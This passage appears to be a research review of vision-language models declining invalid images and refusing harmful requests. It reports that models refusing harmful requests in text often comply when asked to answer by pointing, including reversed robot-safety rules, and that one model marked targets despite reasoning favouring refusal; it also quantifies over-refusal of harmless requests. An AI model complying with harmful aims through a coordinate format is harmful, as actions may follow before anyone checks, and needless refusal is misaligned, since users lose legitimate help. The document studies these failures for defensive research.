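Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often images are invalid, and in the test three-quarters of them are. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 images are invalid, split equally among the three kinds. At the average rates, TIDE would reduce mirages from 45 to about 9, but it would decline about 1,465 valid images instead of 257, or roughly 34 more for each mirage prevented. Some of the questions about those images would have received wrong answers anyway.

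Similar medical images are the hardest case. If a model cannot tell a valid image from an in-domain wrong one, it must decline both at the same rate, d. Its false abstention rate is then d and its mirage rate on the wrong images is 1 − d, so the two add up to 100%. In the earlier version of the experiment, with 39 questions per domain, they came close to this for medical images:

| Domain | In-domain wrong, mirage rate | False abstention | Sum |
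|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology (PathVQA) | 28% | 64% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 62% | 28% | 90% |
| Radiology (VQA-RAD) | 59% | 21% | 80% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 0% | 8% | 8% |

In the medical domains, then, the model hardly distinguished the two kinds of image, and making it decline more often would mostly replace mirages with false abstentions. Some of the "wrong" images may also suit the question. "Is there fluid around the lungs?" fits any chest X-ray, and the model can't tell from the question that the X-ray belongs to another patient. Ahmed and colleagues found only two plausible cases of this kind among 3,000 training pairs, but they searched for matching answers, similar wording and duplicate images, which would miss many such questions. A hospital would do better to check the patient's identity than to rely on the model to notice a mismatch.

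Larger models show less false abstention after training, but they remain weak on in-domain wrong images. The mirage rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fell from 28.1% to 10.1% after training, with false abstention at only 4.6%. On in-domain wrong images, its mirage rate fell only from 30% to 26%.

### Detectors and prompts

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block suspicious inputs. One simple detector computes the similarity between the image and the question with SigLIP, a dual-encoder model, and declines if it falls below a threshold. Ahmed and colleagues compared this and other methods on the development questions:

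| Method, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure of the evidence | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Asking first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |
| SigLIP similarity | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Classifier on the model's internal vectors | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
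| TIDE, declining stage only | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| TIDE, both stages | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

The original model's accuracy is higher here than in the table of training examples because a different judge scored it.

SigLIP similarity, a measure of representational alignment, prevented as many mirages as TIDE did. An alignment score can therefore help if the system declines to answer when the score is low. However, filtering by score can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. SigLIP was also worse at separating valid images from in-domain wrong images (AUROC 0.82) than from blank ones (0.99). With SigLIP's threshold set to match TIDE's false abstention on the main test, TIDE had the lower mirage rate in nine of 13 comparable configurations, and SigLIP in one.

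They also retrained Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes to recognise invalid images and used them as a detector. With the detector, the mirage rate was 13.1% as scored by the text-only judge, compared with 6.4% for the declining stage. The detector also declined more valid images than the declining stage did.

Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tracks the similarity between question and image through the layers of a frozen CLIP model. Across 14 VLMs, the method lowered mirage rates from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5% without training the VLMs. That figure is a share of all inputs, including valid ones, so it is not directly comparable with TIDE's. Miah is also an author of the TIDE paper, so the study is not independent support. The TIDE paper does not include this detector in its comparison.

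### Independent tests of unanswerable questions

Other researchers have found the same tension between answering and declining. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA declined 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also 97.2% of answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) turned answerable questions into unanswerable ones and tested VLMs and systems of several cooperating models. No system scored above 65% on both kinds of question.

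MM-UPD, one of the benchmarks in *Dr. No* (2026), addresses this with dual accuracy, which requires a model to answer a solvable question correctly and decline its unsolvable counterpart, so a model that declines everything scores zero. A model that gets 80% of the solvable questions right and declines 70% of the unsolvable ones has a dual accuracy between 50% and 70%, depending on how its errors overlap. The benchmark also includes questions that fit the image but don't list the correct answer among the options, which TIDE's training does not cover. *Dr. No* steers a model's internal features towards abstention instead of retraining the model.

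A benchmark can also make declining too easy. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes an earlier test that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier given only the image could identify the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy. TIDE's black images have the same weakness, since a model can recognise them without reading the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* instead uses unedited photographs that lack the necessary evidence.

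Ahmed and colleagues did not test TIDE on such photographs, but they did blur valid images. The model trained only to decline did so for 22.2% of questions when the images were sharp and 74.8% with the heaviest blur. The original model's rate rose from 9.8% to 27.4%. The training data did not pair blurred images with declining responses, so the trained model may have learned something more general than how to recognise blank and mismatched pictures. However, it still declined more than a fifth of the questions about sharp images.

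## Paired requests that compare refusal in text with refusal when pointing

Ahmed and colleagues' models learned to decline mainly when shown the kinds of invalid image they had seen in training. Refusal of harmful requests may also be limited to what training covered. Many VLMs can answer in words or by marking a point or box on the image, but safety training mostly teaches them to refuse in words. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful question in text also refuse when asked to answer by pointing.

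This matters because software often acts on coordinates directly. A program that operates a computer may click on the predicted box, and a robot may move towards it, before anyone reads the output.

### The matched pairs

The two requests in a pair share an image and a harmful aim, and differ only in the form of answer they ask for. For example, if a user wants to find an object in a robot's work area that could injure someone, the text version begins "Which object" and the pointing version begins "Point to the object", but the rest is the same. Some models also need a template that asks for coordinates in a fixed format, so the pairs compare two interfaces as well as two opening phrases.

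The 15,401 pairs cover three domains:

- **Direct harm** (659 pairs): the image is harmless, but the request gives it a harmful use.
- **Social bias** (14,578 pairs): the request asks which person in an ambiguous scene fits a stereotype.
- **Robot safety** (164 pairs): the request reverses a safety rule for robots, so that following it would harm a person, the robot or property.

The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sees the image, a copy with the model's points or boxes drawn on it, and the model's raw output. It counts a response as a refusal if the model declines explicitly, marks nothing, or marks only clearly irrelevant or safe objects. In the social bias domain, a written response saying that nothing in the image settles the question also counts as a refusal, though it is closer to declining to answer.

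A model that tries to comply but cannot find the target may look as if it refused. Counting these failures as refusals raises the refusal rate for pointing, so poor localisation would hide a gap between text and pointing rather than create one. Shayegani and colleagues measure localisation separately on PointArena, a set of 982 ordinary pointing tasks. This shows whether a model can point in general, but not whether it could have found the target of a particular harmful request.

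### Refusal rates in the two forms

All five models refused less often when pointing, in every domain. Each cell shows the refusal rate in text and then when pointing:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 93.6% → 74.1% | 56.8% → 7.7% | 45.3% → 1.6% | 78.0% → 9.7% | 41.0% → 3.9% | 62.9% → 19.4% |
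| Social bias | 88.9% → 40.9% | 73.4% → 5.3% | 42.3% → 21.8% | 88.8% → 15.0% | 86.1% → 0.6% | 75.9% → 16.7% |
| Robot safety | 86.0% → 39.6% | 27.4% → 3.7% | 39.6% → 12.2% | 45.7% → 4.9% | 20.1% → 3.0% | 43.8% → 12.7% |

The gap ranges from 17 to 86 points, and VisionReasoner has both extremes. Its gap on robot safety is small only because it refused so few of those requests in text. Refusal in text also poorly predicts refusal when pointing. Qwen3-VL and Claude refused almost the same share of the social bias requests in text, but when pointing, Claude refused nearly three times as many as Qwen3-VL did.

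One possible explanation is that a format made for coordinates gives the model no way to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues tested this with two system prompts, which are general instructions that come before the request. One told the model not to help with dangerous or unethical requests, and the other added that it could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates in the corner of the image.

The prompts raised Claude's refusal rate when pointing from 74.1% to about 88% on direct harm and from 39.6% to as much as 73.2% on robot safety. VisionReasoner's stayed below 5% throughout. For Qwen3-VL on robot safety, the plain safety prompt raised refusal in text from 45.7% to 97.0% but refusal when pointing only from 4.9% to 8.5%, so the gap more than doubled. Permitting placeholders worked better than the plain prompt in some cases and worse in others. It also made Qwen3-VL refuse 43.7% of harmless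 written requests in the direct-harm domain, up from none.

VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On the social bias requests, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model marked a target over 99% of the time. So on at least 63.9% of these requests, the model marked a target even though its reasoning supported refusal. This resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that models often include warnings in harmful answers. The mismatch was specific to social bias, because the reasoning supported refusal on only 12.5% of the direct-harm requests and 3.0% of the robot-safety requests.

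### Whether refusal was taught only in text

Shayegani and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse from text examples and learn to point from examples where the answer is always a set of coordinates, so refusal doesn't carry over when a model has to point instead of answering in text.

They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests that the model should answer, and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. Of the refusals, 20 were for text requests and 100 for pointing requests. They then removed parts of the mixture and retrained the original model each time. The refusal rates are for direct harm, social bias and robot safety, in that order:

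| Training examples | Refusal when pointing | Refusal in text | PointArena accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9% | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7% | 65.5% |
| Full mixture | 96.5 / 92.8 / 68.9% | 92.9 / 93.0 / 79.9% | 65.4% |
| Safety data in text form only | 1.8 / 0.0 / 3.0% | 86.5 / 88.3 / 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Safety data in pointing form only | 94.2 / 91.7 / 71.3% | 95.6 / 96.3 / 84.8% | 68.2% |
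| No harmless safety-related requests | 99.8 / 99.8 / 100% | 99.4 / 100 / 98.8% | 65.1% |
| No examples with coordinates | 100 / 99.9 / 98.8% | 88.9 / 90.9 / 73.8% | 6.7% |

Safety data in text form left refusal when pointing at 0% to 3%, while safety data in pointing form raised refusal in both forms. This supports the explanation, but the two conditions differ in more than the form of their safety data. The text-only condition kept the 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks, so every pointing example the model was trained on required an answer. This probably explains why its refusal rate when pointing fell below the original model's. Similarly, the mirage rate more than doubled when Ahmed and colleagues trained only on valid images. The pointing-only condition had no text examples that could have lowered refusal in text.

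The two conditions also used different numbers of refusals, 20 in one and 100 in the other. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to raise refusal in text, at least on direct harm and robot safety. That is a fair answer on quantity, but all 20 came from the direct-harm domain, and a properly matched comparison would also have balanced the harmless examples. The experiment therefore shows that a few written refusals do not carry over to pointing when the model is also being trained to point on harmless tasks. Developers who train a model to point may well create the same conditions.

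VisionReasoner was trained on a larger mixture of the same kind, with 240 refusals and 2,200 harmless requests, which raised its refusal rate on pointing requests to between 85% and 97% across the three domains. Neither model's training data included robot safety, so the gains there are good evidence that refusal can extend to new kinds of harm. Those gains were uneven, though, with Qwen3-VL refusing 97.2% of the pointing requests that would harm a person, but only 59.0% of those that would harm the robot and 64.0% of those that would harm property.

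### Localisation skill and refusal

With the full mixture, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate when pointing at direct-harm targets rose from 9.7% to 96.5%, while its accuracy on PointArena went from 65.5% to 65.4%. Testing only how well the model finds objects would have missed the change in refusals.

The last two rows of the table show that a refusal rate near 100% can come from caution or from lost ability, and only the localisation score distinguishes the two. When trained without the harmless safety-related requests, the model refused to point in all 300 harmless social-bias controls, but its PointArena accuracy was 65.1%, so it could still point and had learned not to for a whole class of requests. When trained without any coordinate examples, it almost stopped pointing altogether, and the judge scored the empty outputs as refusals.

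Shayegani and colleagues froze the image encoder and the projector, so the language model received the same visual tokens before and after training. These gains did not require moving image tokens closer to text, which is what REGAP does.

They also looked at how training changed the model's internal vectors. They took the average vector for harmful text prompts and the average for harmless ones, and measured how far along the line between them each request lay:

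position = (x − μ<sub>harmless</sub>) · r / ( (μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>) · r )

Here x is the request's vector and r is the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. A position of 0 matches the harmless average and 1 the harmful one. For Qwen3-VL, harmful pointing requests moved from 0.23 to 0.56 and harmless ones from 0.15 to 0.25. For VisionReasoner, harmful requests moved from 0.08 to 0.49 and harmless ones from 0.04 to 0.11. The shift is consistent with the change in behaviour but does not show that the position causes refusal. D'Incà and colleagues found that images can lie far along a similar direction without causing refusals.

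### Over-refusal and the refusal threshold

Fine-tuning also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On controls similar to the training data, over-refusal stayed at or below 5.3%. It rose more on *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an independent test with 300 harmless requests of three kinds. Some have images with an alarming but irrelevant detail, such as a model dinosaur. Others have images that depict a harm in order to oppose it. The rest have an obvious innocent meaning and an unlikely harmful one. The ideal refusal rate is slightly above zero, because for 9% of the requests most of the human reviewers thought an AI could not answer without giving harmful content.

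Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7% after training on the full mixture. All of the increase came from two of the benchmark's three kinds of request. Refusals rose from 17% to 28% for images that oppose a harm and from 9% to 26% for requests with an unlikely harmful meaning. When the safety data was in pointing form only, the overall rate reached 55.0%, presumably because the model had seen no harmless text requests. Without the harmless safety-related requests, the rate reached 91.3%.

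Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, use signal detection theory to separate better judgement from a greater readiness to refuse everything. If a model refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share F of harmless ones, then

separation d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a separation of 2 and a threshold of 0. One that refuses 98% and 50% has about the same separation and a threshold of −1. It is stricter, but no better at judging requests.

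The same formulas can be applied to Shayegani and colleagues' results, because MOSSBench also has harmful versions of its requests. The last row is one of Zhang and colleagues' own cases, in which they attached a blank white image to text requests:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, pointing, direct harm, after training | 9.7% → 96.5% | 1.0% → 3.7% | 1.0 → 3.6 |
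| Qwen3-VL-8B, MOSSBench, after training | 73.8% → 85.2% | 15.3% → 24.7% | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| VisionReasoner-7B, MOSSBench, after training | 48.0% → 80.3% | 2.3% → 13.0% | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, with a blank image | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 1.5 → 1.2 |

When pointing, Qwen3-VL became much better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. On MOSSBench, which uses written answers and unfamiliar requests, both models mainly became stricter. VisionReasoner's refusals of harmful requests rose by 32 points there, and only the results on harmless requests show that this was mainly strictness rather than better judgement.

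The blank image made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more harmful requests but separate them less well from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 22 settings, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. A blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of them, making ten stricter and seven looser. In all 14 settings where refusals of both harmful and harmless requests clearly changed, both moved in the same direction. These results qualify the earlier ten-model comparison, in which a blank image made no difference on average, because an average near zero can hide shifts in opposite directions.

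Greater safety does not have to come with more over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 text-only language models and found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. With 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate tradeoff is still possible. But some models did poorly or well on both measures. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both.

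### Safety training with and without harmless examples

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. VLGuard fine-tunes a model on safety examples, and Think-in-Safety fine-tunes it on written reasoning about safety. The SafeGRPO method uses reinforcement learning that rewards the model for refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones.

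| | Average safety score | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.3 | 21.0% | 87.4% |
| VLGuard | 97.0 | 95.0% | 19.2% |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 64.0% | 63.2% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 20.0% | 88.2% |

The three trained models' safety scores differ by at most about two points, although one model refused almost everything on MOSSBench. That model's POPE accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable yes or no answer. Shayegani and colleagues cite the 95.0% and 64.0% figures to argue that their own increase is modest. Those figures are a weak standard for comparison, and the SafeGRPO result suggests that the increase may be avoidable.

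A model can also ask what the user means. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to do this and penalises over-refusal. The trained model refused 19.7% of harmless MOSSBench requests, compared with 24.6% for the original model and 33.5% for a version trained without the penalty. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring rule, because the MOSSBench judging prompt that Rong and colleagues reproduce counts asking for confirmation as compliance.

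Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, use pairs of a different kind for training. Each of their 10,115 pairs has one written question and two images, one that makes the question harmful and one that leaves it harmless. For example, a question about planning an event becomes harmful beside a picture of a riot. A model cannot respond correctly to both halves of a pair from the text alone, so this training links refusal directly to the use of the image. One part of the loss compares a good response y under its own image m and under the other image m′:

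L = −log σ( β [ r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q) ] )

Here q is the question, σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the preference, and r measures how strongly the model favors a response. The loss is low when the response is much more likely with the right image.

On eight safety benchmarks, the average share of harmless responses from Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 71.5% to 96.9%, slightly above the 95.5% reached with the best of four other preference datasets. Wu and colleagues also report less over-refusal than with the other datasets. Removing the image pairs, or replacing the second image with a random crop of the first, worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal. The content of the images seems to matter here, whereas Shrestha and colleagues had found that random image regions worked as well as meaningful ones for accuracy.

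Over-refusal rose and then fell as the amount of training data increased. The average rate on MOSSBench and a second set of harmless requests was 4.1% with 1,000 examples, 8.9% with 20,000, and 6.3% with all 53,101. Over the same three amounts, the safety score rose from 87.9% to 95.9% and then 96.9%. The training improved written answers, but Wu and colleagues did not test pointing.

### When a refusal may be the right response

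Over-refusal is harder to define when a harmless request comes with a harmful image. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked 18 models to describe images that contained only a written instruction, either harmful or harmless. When the instruction was harmful, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. When it was harmless, 17 of the 18 models refused less than 2% of the time.

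Ren and colleagues include the harmless instructions to check that models can read the images and follow the request. These instructions are not a strong test of over-refusal, because they replace the dangerous item with something plainly harmless, such as a cake. Llama-4-Scout's 12.7% refusal rate on them came from misreading the task rather than from caution.

Ren and colleagues consider the ideal response to a harmful image to be a "safe completion", which describes the picture and warns about the harmful text without repeating it. Their judge can count such a response as both a refusal and a safe completion, and the human baseline scored 100% on both. They therefore estimate over-refusal by subtracting the safe completion rate from the refusal rate. This gives 1.6% for GPT-5-Nano (14.5% − 12.9%), so most of its apparent refusals were the preferred response. For GPT-4.1, it gives 70.2%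 (70.4% − 0.2%).

Even the corrected figure depends on a judgement about what the model should do. A user may need to know what a threatening message in a photograph says, while a developer may not want the model to reproduce it. Ren and colleagues treat refusal as a legitimate design choice in such cases. A model should at least apply that choice consistently, but GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose from 70% to 82% when the researchers added visual noise behind the same words.
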